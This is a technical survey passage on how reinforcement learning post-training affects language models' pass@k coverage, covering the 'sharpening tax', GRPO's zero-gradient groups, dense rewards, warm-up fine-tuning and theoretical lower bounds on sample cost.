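*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same loss of coverage in much newer models. It compared 14 pretrained models from the Gemma 4, Ministral 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families with their released post-trained versions, using 128 attempts at every task. The tasks came from three benchmarks for agents, which are models that act by calling tools: BFCL (function calls over several turns), WebShop (buying a product that matches a description) and ACEBench (a mixture of tool-use tasks). These benchmarks check what the agent did, so getting the right final answer by luck is less of a concern than in mathematics.

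Pretrained models usually can't call tools in the format a benchmark expects. Oh and colleagues gave them a plain-text explanation of the format, without solved examples, and used a program to convert their text into tool calls. The post-trained models used each benchmark's normal interface, with their optional extended reasoning switched off.

For Gemma-4-31B on WebShop, post-training moved many tasks to one extreme or the other:

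| Result over 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes solved | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

After post-training, a third of all the tasks went from solved at least once to never solved, and only 1.4% went the other way. Some of the "never solved" tasks may still be solvable with more attempts. In a separate run with 32 attempts per task, post-training raised accuracy on a single attempt from 18.2% to 40.3%. The post-trained model is therefore much better for a single attempt, but after about three attempts per task, the base model has solved more of the tasks at least once.

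This was the largest fall in coverage in the study, and post-training often raised it instead. At 128 attempts, coverage fell in 26 of the 42 model-benchmark pairs and rose in 16. Counting only differences with a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, it fell in 18 and rose in 13. Most of the rises were on BFCL, where many base models rarely made valid tool calls. Averaged over the largest model in each family, the base models overtook the post-trained ones at about 22 attempts, while the smallest base models never caught up.

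The developers of these models haven't published their full training recipes, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of earlier stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured the diversity of a model's outputs after each stage. Supervised fine-tuning alone removed 62% of the base model's diversity in a "Think" series of models and 38% in an "Instruct" series, averaged over 15 tasks. Some of this loss may be harmless, because a model that is nearly always right has fewer wrong answers to vary. The fine-tuned "Think" model lost more diversity on GSM8K, where it was right 92% of the time, than on geometry problems, where it was right half the time.

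### The sharpening tax

Oh and colleagues summarise the effect of post-training with a number they call the sharpening tax. They first measure how much a model gains from further attempts, up to a budget of K:

S(K) = the average, over k from 1 to K − 1, of (pass@K − pass@k) / (1 − pass@1)

The tax is S(K) for the base model minus S(K) for the post-trained model. With two attempts, S(2) is the chance that the second succeeds when the first has failed. If a base model solves every task half the time, S(2) is 0.5. If post-training makes the model always solve half the tasks and never solve the rest, S(2) falls to zero and the tax is 0.5, although accuracy is still 50%.

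At 128 attempts the tax was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations. It is easy to misread this as a loss of coverage in 36 cases. A post-trained model that always solved 90% of the tasks and never solved the rest would have an S of zero, so it would pay a positive tax against any base model that gains from retries, however weak that base model was. Four of the results show how far the two measures can diverge:

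| Model and benchmark | Base coverage | Post-trained coverage | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B, BFCL | 47.0% | 74.0% | +0.075 |
| Gemma-4-31B, BFCL | 90.5% | 83.5% | +0.073 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 87.6% | 56.0% | +0.036 |
| Ministral-3-3B, BFCL | 24.0% | 61.5% | −0.027 |

The first two rows have almost the same tax, but coverage rose by 27 points in one and fell by 7 in the other. The row with the largest fall in coverage has a fairly small tax. The tax measures how much less a model depends on retries after post-training, so coverage has to be reported separately.

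The tax is often negative for the smallest models at budgets of eight attempts or fewer. At 128 attempts, six values were still negative. Three were on BFCL, for Ministral-3-3B and the two smallest Qwen2.5 models. Post-training had taught these models to write valid tool calls, which made retries more useful. Two others were within 0.005 of zero, but the sixth was −0.026, for a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on ACEBench.

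### Changing the temperature during training

Sampling a post-trained model at a higher temperature usually recovered some coverage at large budgets, but it never improved accuracy on a single attempt and sometimes reduced it. Raising the temperature had little effect on Gemma-4-31B, the most strongly sharpened model.

Oh and colleagues instead varied the temperature separately for each task during reinforcement learning. Their method keeps a running estimate of the model's success rate on the task, giving recent attempts more weight. It then draws a success rate at random from the plausible range and compares it with a target, which in most runs rose from 25% to 50% over training. In the main experiments, the temperature was 1.5 for a draw of zero, 1 for a draw at the target and 0.67 for a draw of 100%. Hard tasks therefore get more varied attempts, which can give training more successes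 to reward.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in two small puzzle games, using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Training | Sokoban pass@1 | Sokoban pass@128 | FrozenLake pass@1 | FrozenLake pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.7% | 76.6% | 26.3% | 89.1% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 46.5% | 55.0% | 63.7% | 74.1% |
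| PPO, temperature 1.5 | 57.4% | 64.4% | 62.8% | 68.4% |
| PPO, temperature set per task | 61.1% | 69.7% | 65.0% | 80.0% |

Setting the temperature per task gave the best average accuracy and coverage of the three training methods, but its coverage was still below the starting model's. A fixed temperature of 1.5 gave much of the same gain on Sokoban, though it lowered coverage on FrozenLake. The 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

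### Overtraining on problems already solved

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute much of the coverage loss in reinforcement learning to continued training on problems the model can already solve. RLVR often draws only eight samples per problem. If one of them is correct, a simple estimate of p, the success rate per sample, is 1/8, and pass@256 is then 1 − (7/8)^256, or about 1.4 × 10^−15 below 1. Even if the success was lucky and p is only 0.01, pass@256 is 92%. More training on the problem can make the model more reliable, but pass@256 has little or no room to improve.

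Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs. The share of training problems it solved in at least seven of eight samples rose from 16.0% to 64.3%, so training increasingly went to problems the model had nearly mastered. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

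Some of the losses on individual problems were too large to be sampling noise. Across these two benchmarks and AIME 2025, the base model solved 711 problems at least once in 256 samples. After 20 epochs of training, the model failed 152 of them in all 256 samples, including 32 that the base model had solved at least five times. If a problem's success rate p had stayed the same, a split of five successes for the base model and none for the trained model would occur only about 3% of the time. The trained model also solved 38 problems that the base model had not, far too few to make up for the losses.

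Tests that draw few samples per problem can miss this kind of loss. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compared RL-trained models with their starting models at 5 and 10 samples and found no consistent loss of coverage. Gains in pass@1 generally came with gains in pass@k. The small number of samples may not fully explain the disagreement, though, because on MATH-500 a model that Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained with a basic algorithm for 20 epochs fell slightly below its base model at only four samples.

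Raising p on one problem never lowers pass@k on that problem, so the harm from overtraining must come largely from side effects on other problems, which share the same model weights. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that problems the base model rarely solves are the most vulnerable. If p is 0.01, eight samples contain no correct solution 92% of the time, so a rare solution may disappear before training has reinforced it often enough. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, point to wrong lines of reasoning that training has accidentally reinforced, which then crowd out valid ones. When they penalised these overconfident errors more heavily than other errors, pass@k improved across the range they tested in three model families.

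An experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues fits this emphasis on confident errors. They trained only on problems where all eight samples were wrong, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Training could only make those wrong attempts less likely, which left more probability for everything else. The base model could probably already solve many of these problems. If it solves a problem on 5% of attempts, all eight samples will be wrong 66% of the time, but 256 samples would almost certainly include a correct answer.

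The full method gives the most weight to problems with no successes, some weight to problems with one to three successes, and none to the rest. It also gives correct samples less weight than wrong ones. On OlympiadBench, it raised pass@1 from 28.5% to 37.1% and kept pass@256 at the base model's 78.5%. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, reached a higher pass@1 of 39.6% but lost coverage at large k. On AIME 2025, the full method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, but this is only three more problems out of 30, and each method had only one training run.

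Stopping training earlier recovers much of the coverage without a new method. In a run that gave less weight to correct samples but trained on every problem, pass@256 on OlympiadBench was 77.4% after 5 epochs and 73.7% after 20. The extra 15 epochs raised pass@1 from 36.3% to 38.5%.

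## Why training on rewards stalls when no sample succeeds

Reinforcement learning uses samples on problems the model has already mastered and on problems where every attempt fails. With the algorithm most studies use, a problem whose samples all fail has no effect on what the model learns from rewards. The model can still come to solve that problem, but only with help from something other than the rewards for those samples.

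### One training step

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), compares several attempts at the same problem. One step has four parts:

1. Draw a group of G samples from the current model.
2. Give each sample a reward r. With a verifier, r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Compute each sample's advantage, A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards.
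4. Move the model's weights in the direction given by the average of A × ∇ log P(sample) over the group.

The term ∇ log P(sample) is the direction of weight change that raises that sample's probability fastest. A positive advantage makes the sample more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can shift each token's probability and penalises drift from a reference model.

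Suppose one of eight samples is correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct sample has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. If all eight are wrong or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator of every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. Every advantage is then exactly zero, and so is the average in the last step, whatever the samples contain.

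*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this failure is easy to miss because the usual graphs of loss and accuracy look stable while it happens. The drift penalty can still change the weights, but it carries no information about which answers are right.

A different algorithm can get a gradient from failures. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained only on all-wrong groups, they scored each failure −1 and did not subtract the mean. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, penalise failed attempts more strongly if the model's uncertainty was concentrated near the start, where a different choice might have changed the rest of the attempt. They report a 10-point gain in pass@256 on AIME 2024, which is three problems. On a very hard problem, though, making some wrong attempts less likely does little, because nearly everything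 else the model might write is also wrong.

### What a rare success costs

A group of G samples gives no gradient if all of them are correct or all are wrong. This happens with probability (1 − p)^G + p^G, where p is the chance that one sample is correct. When p = 0.001, only 0.8% of groups of eight contain a correct sample, so almost all of them give no gradient.

| Samples per group | Chance of at least one success | Average passes until one occurs | Average samples drawn by then |
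|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | 125 | 1,000 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 16 | 1,030 |
| 256 | 22.6% | 4.4 | 1,130 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1.6 | 1,580 |

With larger groups, the first success comes in fewer passes through the training data, but it still takes about 1/p samples. In twenty passes with groups of eight, as in the overtraining experiments, this problem would have a 15% chance of producing at least one success.

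*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off between group size and the number of problems per step. The sample budget for each step is the product of the two, so larger groups mean fewer problems. Choosing problems well can move samples to where gradients exist, but it cannot create a gradient where p is zero. Dynamic sampling, a common version of this approach, discards uniform groups and draws new ones until the batch is full. Every update then uses informative groups, but the discarded samples still take computation, and the hardest problems are among the most likely to drop out.

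GRPO gives a rare success a lot of weight. Because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the only success in a group of G samples gets an advantage of √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for eight samples and 7.9 for 64. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the general form for a success rate p as √((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero. The large weight helps the model learn more from a rare success, but it doesn't help produce one, and a lucky guess gets the same weight.

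Uniform groups also occur outside extreme cases. With groups of eight, more than half are uniform once p falls below about 8%. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) found that 85% of groups gave no gradient at the worst point of training. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems whose samples all failed and the model's relative performance. This correlation doesn't show how much the missing gradients hurt performance, since a weaker model will also fail on more problems.

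### How other problems can help

A zero gradient on one problem does not mean that the problem will stay unsolved, because the same weights produce the solutions to every problem. If g is the gradient from problem A and η is the size of the update, then to a first approximation

change in log p(B) ≈ η × (g · ∇ log p(B))

The dot product is positive when the change that helps with A also helps with B. Since the formula is for log p, each update multiplies p(B) by some factor. Fifty updates that each raise p(B) by 10% would multiply it by 117, taking it from one in a million to about one in 8,500, without any rewarded attempts at B.

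Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, showed training stall in this way on a path-finding task. The model sees a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and must write the path from the centre to a given endpoint. On graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never earned a reward and did not improve when trained with a version of GRPO. When half of the training problems were graphs with five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the large graphs with the same algorithm. A model trained only on the smaller graphs could already solve about 65% of the large ones.

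Easier problems helped only if they required the right method. When the easier graphs had two branches of five nodes, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer, which fails on graphs with ten branches. When they had five branches of two nodes, it learned to look the answer up directly in the list. Neither mixture helped with the large graphs, but combining all the sizes did, so there was no need to know in advance which easier problems would be useful. This result comes from one small model on one artificial task, where the harder problems need the same procedure as the easier ones.

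Transfer also occurs in mathematics, but it is less complete. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, including 147 that it had failed 64 times out of 64. Average pass@8 on those 147 rose from 2.2% to about 24% in the first 300 to 400 steps, then levelled off. After 1,200 steps, the model still failed more than three quarters of them in all eight samples. Eight samples are a weak test, since a model with a 2% chance of success per sample would fail all eight 85% of the time, but the plateau suggests that training on the other problems had stopped helping.

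The base model had also failed 64 times on each of 22 problems that were never in the training set. Accuracy on these rose from 0.6% to 23.9%, entirely because of training on other problems.

Some apparent breakthroughs are only sampling noise. Zhu and colleagues continued training one partly trained model in two ways, using the same 1,024 problems but different random samples. In each continuation, about 120 problems went from no success in 64 samples to at least one, but 116 and 103 went from at least one success to none. Many of these problems probably had a small success probability p throughout, so whether a success appeared was partly luck.

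Transfer can also do harm through interference, which *POPE* (2026) describes as learning on some problems holding back learning on others. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), a model trained only on hard problems steadily improved its pass@128 on problems the base model had never solved, but gradually forgot easier ones.

### Rewards for partial success

Another way to get a gradient is a dense reward, which gives credit for partial progress. It helps only if it differs between failed attempts. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two methods that score each step of a solution by completing it several times from that point and counting how often the result is correct. When no completion succeeds, every step scores zero, so there is still no gradient.

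They then scored the steps using stronger models, which could solve the large graphs. About half the steps now had a non-zero score, but the trained model still solved none of the graphs and often ended up repeating characters. Their explanation is that steps useful to a stronger model were a poor guide for the weak one.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, used dense rewards that don't depend on any attempt succeeding, and also directly changed the starting probability of success. In the first task, a model had to produce the exact "box of chocolates" line from *Forrest Gump*. They trained three versions of each model: the base model, one fine-tuned to produce the line more often, and one fine-tuned to avoid it. The sparse reward went only to samples that contained the exact line.

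| Model | Base model, before and after training | Fine-tuned towards the line, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.8% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.0% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 8.0% → 92.5% |

All four models fine-tuned to avoid the line stayed at zero. Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then learned quickly. Clay and colleagues write that Qwen3-1.7B "failed entirely", but its success rate rose about twentyfold, to 10.0%. It was learning slowly and might have got further with more steps. The comparison within each model is the most informative, because the four models differ in more than their starting probability.

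The dense reward for this task was 1 − d/L, where d is the edit distance between the output and the line (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other) and L is the length of the longer text. With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8% and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0%. When Qwen3-1.7B had first been fine-tuned towards the line, the dense reward worked less well than the sparse one, probably because near misses earned almost as much as the exact words.

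The second task was a single AIME 2025 problem, which asks how many pairs of integers x and y from −100 to 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y). The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67. These add up to 118, but (0, 0) is counted twice, so the answer is 117. For the dense reward, a larger language model checked each attempt for five milestones, such as finding the right relation between x and y. The milestones were worth up to 0.6 in total, with later ones worth more. An answer of 117 earned 1 and an answer of 118 earned 0.6, while attempts lost points if they repeated the same steps or left out the final answer.

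| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Base model | Fine-tuned towards the answer | Fine-tuned away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 26.6% | 0% |
| Sparse reward | 10.2% | 85.9% | 0% |
| Dense reward | 92.2% | 86.7% | 0% |

The jump from 3.9% to 92.2% shows how much a good dense reward can speed up learning. It does not support the conclusion that dense rewards teach behaviour with "vanishing support in the base model", because about one sample in 26 was already correct before training. In both tasks, every model with no observed success at the start still had none after training with the dense reward. No observed success meant zero in 10,000 samples for the quotation, which puts p below about 0.03%, but zero in only 128 for the AIME problem, so p could have been as high as 2.3% there.

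The model fine-tuned away from the AIME answer did learn something, as its average dense reward rose to about 0.6. An attempt earns that much for answering 118 or for reaching all five milestones without the right answer. The model may have recovered most of the reasoning while its earlier fine-tuning still suppressed the correct answer, 117.

These very small tests use one line of text and one mathematics problem, each for both training and testing. They show how starting probability and reward affect learning on each target, but they don't measure transfer to new problems. The milestones also came from a known solution, which isn't available for a problem nobody has solved.

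### Formulas the base model rarely finds

In *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models*, Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the role of starting probability on a larger set of problems. They wrote problems about physical relationships, mostly from atmospheric science, in which a familiar formula fails under certain conditions. For example, the warming effect of extra carbon dioxide is roughly proportional to the amount added only when that amount is small. For a doubling, the proportional formula gives 5.35 watts per square metre, while the correct logarithmic one gives 3.71. Each relationship, or mechanism, has an "inside" version where the familiar formula holds and an "outside" version where it fails.

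The model answers by writing a program, and the verifier runs it and checks the result. Before training, Ran and colleagues drew 1,280 outside samples per mechanism from each base model, 64 for each of 20 problems. They then trained with groups of eight, a GRPO-style advantage and dynamic sampling. They counted a mechanism as learned if accuracy on its outside version reached 50% after training.

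Qwen3-8B produced no correct sample for 14 mechanisms, and 13 of them stayed unlearned in every run that began from the base model. Qwen3.5-9B produced no correct sample for five mechanisms and learned two of them. For Qwen3-8B, the share of mechanisms learned rose steeply with the base model's success rate. The last column uses the formula for mixed groups, 1 − (1 − p)^8 − p^8.

| Base model's success rate per sample | Mechanisms learned | Chance that a group of eight is mixed |
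|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | 6 of 32 | below 4% |
| 0.5% to 2% | 10 of 14 | 4% to 15% |
| 2% to 10% | 7 of 9 | 15% to 57% |
| Above 10% | 10 of 10 | above 57% |

The pattern was less regular for Qwen3.5-9B, which learned four of nine mechanisms in the lowest group and all 16 in the highest, with only seven in between. Success rates also overstate what the base models could do. When Ran and colleagues reran some of the rare correct programs with new numbers, only about half still gave the right answer.

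Ran and colleagues gave one trained Qwen3-8B another 200 steps on eight of the mechanisms it had failed to learn, with roughly ten times as many samples per problem, and it still learned none of them. For seven of the eight, none of the roughly 8,500 outside samples per mechanism earned a reward, which puts the average success rate below about 0.035%.

This run was also a demanding test of transfer. The model solved the inside versions 100% of the time, and the outside versions differ from them by a single condition. But the model had learned the familiar formula, which is wrong for the outside versions. After training with the answer reward, 74.5% of the remaining wrong answers on the outside versions matched that formula, compared with 29.8% for the base model, although the two figures cover different sets of mechanisms.

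A control with random rewards shows that a gradient alone is not enough. Each sample's reward was a coin flip, so fewer than 1% of groups of eight would have had identical rewards, and nearly all gave a gradient. In a separate experiment on 190 ordinary atmospheric-science problems, training on correct answers raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on new problems by roughly 19 to 24 points. With random rewards, accuracy on nine test sets changed by between −3.9 and +3.0 points.

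### Giving the model a first success

Ran and colleagues got better results by training the model on some correct solutions before reinforcement learning. They showed the base model an outside problem with the correct formula, kept a program that worked on both versions, and removed the formula from the problem. They then fine-tuned the model on these examples and on some of its own correct solutions to standard problems. After reinforcement learning, accuracy was 33.1 points higher with this warm-up than without it.

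A randomized experiment tested whether the examples caused the improvement. Each of 17 mechanisms that Qwen3-8B rarely solved and had failed to learn was randomly assigned zero, one, two or four examples, separately for two training seeds. The model learned the mechanism in 16 of the 26 cases with examples and in none of the eight without. Average accuracy was 61.3 points higher with examples (95% interval 38.5 to 82.9).

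Much of the gain appeared only during reinforcement learning. With one example, accuracy rose from 3.3% after the warm-up to 55.0% after reinforcement learning. With four, it rose from 50.6% to 87.5%. A small increase in the starting probability of a correct solution was often enough for reinforcement learning to produce the remaining gain.

Repeating the experiment with Ministral 3 8B gave a similar average difference of 50 points, but the interval ran from −20 to 94.4 and the result missed the criterion set in advance. Only three mechanisms served as controls, and the model learned one of them without any examples. The general part of the warm-up had raised that mechanism's success rate from zero to between 0.2% and 1.1%, and reinforcement learning then raised it further. The two models went on to learn all 22 cases that had examples and reached a 2% success rate after the warm-up, though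 Ran and colleagues chose that threshold after seeing the data.

Fine-tuning with the formula stated in a sentence instead of a worked program changed final accuracy by only 6.5 points, with an interval that included zero. Token-by-token guidance was more effective. A frozen copy of Qwen3-8B was given the correct formula and guided the training of another copy that wasn't. On seven mechanisms that the base model had never solved without the formula, accuracy rose from 0% to 70.7%. It stayed at 0% when the frozen copy was given no formula or the wrong one.

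These experiments trained only models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, with extended reasoning switched off, and the test problems came from the same templates as the training problems. Other language models can handle the mechanisms. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 97% to 99% on a related set of 46 problems with extended reasoning switched on.

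## What has been proved about the cost of missing support

A training run that stalls might have succeeded with a better algorithm. For simplified models, theorems can rule this out by proving at least how many samples any algorithm of a certain kind would need. They also distinguish between the number of samples an algorithm draws from a model and the number of rewards it requests. Missing support always increases the number of samples, but not necessarily the number of rewards.

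### The coverage coefficient

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, ask how cheaply an algorithm can find high-reward answers when it starts from a given base model. The algorithm tries to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. KL divergence is the average of log(new probability / base probability) over the new model's answers, so it measures how far the model has moved. The model that does best on this objective, called the optimal policy, has a simple form:

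π*(answer) ∝ π_base(answer) × e^(reward/β)

The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio π*(answer) / π_base(answer) over all problems and answers. On a single problem where correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, a base model that succeeds with probability p gives

C = e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p × e^(1/β))

With β = 0.1, this works out as follows:

| Base model's success rate p | Coverage coefficient C | Optimal policy's success rate |
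|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 99.96% |
| 0.001 | 957 | 95.7% |
| 0.000001 | 21,552 | 2.2% |

In the first two rows, C is close to 1/p, the average number of samples needed for one success. In the last row, C is near its maximum of e^(1/β), about 22,000. Even the optimal policy usually fails there because the penalty for moving away from the base model is so large compared with the reward, so the limit on C doesn't mean that very hard problems become easy to solve.

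Foster and colleagues prove that the number of samples any algorithm needs is at least of the order of

min(C, e^(R_max/β))

where R_max is the largest possible reward. C can never exceed e^(R_max/β), so in this informal version the minimum is always C. The exact theorem is weaker. For rewards up to 1, its cap is e^(1/(2β)), which is only about 148 when β = 0.1, and it needs a model with at least about 1/β³ adjustable weights to reach that cap.

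The theorem covers models in which each answer has a fixed list of d numbers, called features, and training adjusts one weight per feature. This is like freezing every layer of a neural network except the last. The proof uses a single problem with one hidden correct answer. The base model gives that answer with probability about 1/C and otherwise gives a useless one. The algorithm may sample from any reweighted version of the model, but reweighting helps only if the weights point in nearly the same direction as the hidden answer's features. The algorithm can't determine that direction before it has sampled the answer, and with many features almost every guess is nearly at right angles to it.

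This leaves the algorithm three ways to find the answer: trying a number of directions that grows exponentially with d, drawing about C samples from the base model, or requesting rewards for at least an eighth of all possible answers without having sampled them.

### Few rewards, many samples

Getting a reward can take much more work than drawing a sample, for example when a person has to judge the answer. An algorithm could draw a million answers and request rewards for only a thousand of them. Foster and colleagues show that an algorithm can learn from few rewards even without good coverage. An earlier method called XPO, which encourages the model to try unfamiliar answers, comes within ε of the best objective value after roughly d²/ε² reward requests, however large C is.

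But XPO has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and there is no known fast way to do this. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm can both run fast and learn from few rewards if it explores only by sampling from models in the trained family. The proof assumes the randomised exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about which problems computers can solve quickly.

Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, gets around this by doing more work at sampling time:

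1. It draws many pairs of answers from the base model, but asks for rewards only when the features of a pair differ in a way it has not yet measured. The number of such pairs is limited by d, however many samples it draws.
2. It fits a reward predictor to the results and uses it to choose among further samples from the base model. Where the features are unfamiliar, it ignores the predictor. Rewards for the chosen answers then improve the predictor.

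SpannerSampling uses rewards efficiently because the number it needs doesn't depend on C, but the number of samples it needs grows in proportion to C. Even after training, the system may need about C base-model samples for every answer, so SpannerSampling doesn't produce a model that can solve the problem in one attempt.

The lower bound uses a single problem, so it does not account for learning from easier ones, as the model did in Prakash and Buvanesh's path-finding experiment. It bounds the work needed to find a solution when nothing else provides information about it.

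### The cost of policy gradient

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analyse an algorithm closer to those in use. It belongs to the policy gradient family, which includes GRPO, and changes the weights only after a correct sample. They too assume fixed features. They also assume that each problem has exactly one correct solution, a string of N tokens from a vocabulary of k, and that some setting of the weights scores every correct next token at least γ higher than any other token when the earlier tokens are correct. Learning is harder when γ, called the margin, is small.

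Suppose the base model gives the correct solution with probability at least α. Leaving out logarithms, policy gradient can then reduce the error rate to ε with a number of reward queries of order

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

The algorithm first lets the current model try each problem once. If that attempt fails, it searches for the solution with up to about 1/α more samples, half from the base model and half random strings. The model makes about 1/γ² mistakes before it has learned the task, so these searches take about 1/(αγ²) queries in total. The other 1/(εγ²) queries are the first attempts, one per problem, on enough problems to bring the error down to ε.

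With α = 0.001, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, the formula gives 110,000 queries. If the algorithm could check only one sample per problem, the bound would be 1/(αεγ²), or 10 million.

On a whole set of problems, α varies. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu replace it with the likelihood quantile LQ(ε), which is the probability of a correct solution that the base model reaches on all but a share ε of the problems. Take a base model with these success rates:

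| Share of problems | Probability of the correct solution |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2 |
| 8% | 0.001 |
| 2% | k^(−N), the same as a random string |

Here LQ(0.15) is 0.2, LQ(0.05) is 0.001 and LQ(0.01) is k^(−N). An error rate of 5% is therefore practical, but the bound for reaching 1% includes a factor of k^N, because the model must then solve some of the last 2% of problems.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that any algorithm that learns from outcome rewards and can use the base model needs roughly 1/(LQ(ε) × γ²) queries in the worst case. An outcome reward of zero provides very little information because it rules out only one of the k^N possible strings.

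They also prove that better supervised training can't avoid this barrier. With fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) worked examples, any training method can leave LQ(ε) no higher than k^(−N). With many more examples than that, ordinary training already brings the error down to about ε. In the worst case, then, outcome rewards never efficiently turn a mediocre model into a much better one.

Real models often avoid this worst case. DeepSeek's large gain on AIME 2024, for example, required the model to start with a usable chance of success, either on problems it usually failed or on others that taught it the same skills. The coverage curves of Brown and colleagues suggest that many problems lie between those a model solves easily and those on which it does no better than chance, and that the model can find a solution to them within a few thousand samples.

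### What checking every token changes

The algorithm needs far fewer checks if a verifier can test after each token whether the solution is still correct. It can then build the solution one token at a time, redrawing each token until the verifier accepts it. The table shows the average number of checks needed to find one correct solution when the vocabulary has four tokens and every correct token has the same probability.

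| Probability of each correct token | 10 tokens, checking whole solutions | 10 tokens, checking each token | 100 tokens, checking whole solutions | 100 tokens, checking each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (random) | 1,048,576 | 40 | 1.6 × 10^60 | 400 |
| 50% | 1,024 | 20 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 200 |
| 90% | 2.9 | 11 | about 38,000 | 111 |

The number of checks needed grows exponentially with the length of the solution if only whole solutions are checked, and in proportion to length if each token is checked. Checking whole solutions takes fewer checks when the model is already good and the solution is short, as in the bottom left of the table.

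With process rewards, the ordinary likelihood quantile is replaced by a token-level one, which uses the lowest probability the base model gives to any correct next token in each problem. If the model guesses uniformly among k tokens, this probability is 1/k, however long the solution is. For solutions of N tokens, the worst-case number of reward queries falls from order (k^N + 1/ε)/γ² to order (Nk + 1/ε)/γ².

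However, anyone with access to this verifier could construct the correct solution in about Nk checks, so it provides almost as much information as a worked solution. For an unsolved problem, usually nobody has such a verifier. Prakash and Buvanesh found that estimating process rewards from the model's own completions doesn't help at the start either. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume accurate process rewards and leave open how an algorithm could learn them efficiently.

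Foster and colleagues prove a related result using rewards only for complete answers, without process rewards. Even when the largest ratio between the optimal policy's probabilities and the base model's is at most 2 for each token, it can be 2^N for a whole solution. The computation their token-level algorithm needs depends on the smaller, per-token ratio. However, the algorithm assumes that token-level features can represent the optimal policy exactly, and they show that this assumption can fail even when the reward is a simple function of the features.

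Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu tested their theory on an artificial task with 128-token solutions and a vocabulary of 32. The problems fell into 32 clusters, and in four of them the base model's probability of a correct solution was below 10^(−12). After 4,000 training steps with 1,024 samples each, outcome rewards had not improved any of these four, while process rewards had raised their average. About four million samples would almost never include a correct solution to these problems, so outcome rewards could have helped only through transfer from the other 28 clusters. Little could transfer because the inputs in different clusters were almost orthogonal.

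Their evidence from real models is weaker. They drew 64 samples per MATH-500 problem from Qwen3-8B and its pretrained version. The post-trained model had a higher likelihood quantile over much of the range, but each model's estimate was zero on its hardest problems. They conclude that post-training did not extend the model's support. But 64 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 4.6%, and comparing quantiles doesn't show whether the two models failed the same problems.

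### Why next-token training can improve coverage

A base model gets much of its support from pretraining, and developers usually judge pretraining by cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability) that the model gives to the data. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that another quantity matters more for later gains. Their coverage profile is

Cov_N = the probability that π_data(solution) / π_model(solution) is at least N

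for solutions drawn from the data. It is the share of the data's solutions that the model makes at least N times too unlikely, so lower is better. They prove that best-of-N works if this share is small and fails if it is large, given a reward that identifies correct answers. This requires the data to cover the task, since imitating the data can't be expected to provide solutions that the data lacks.

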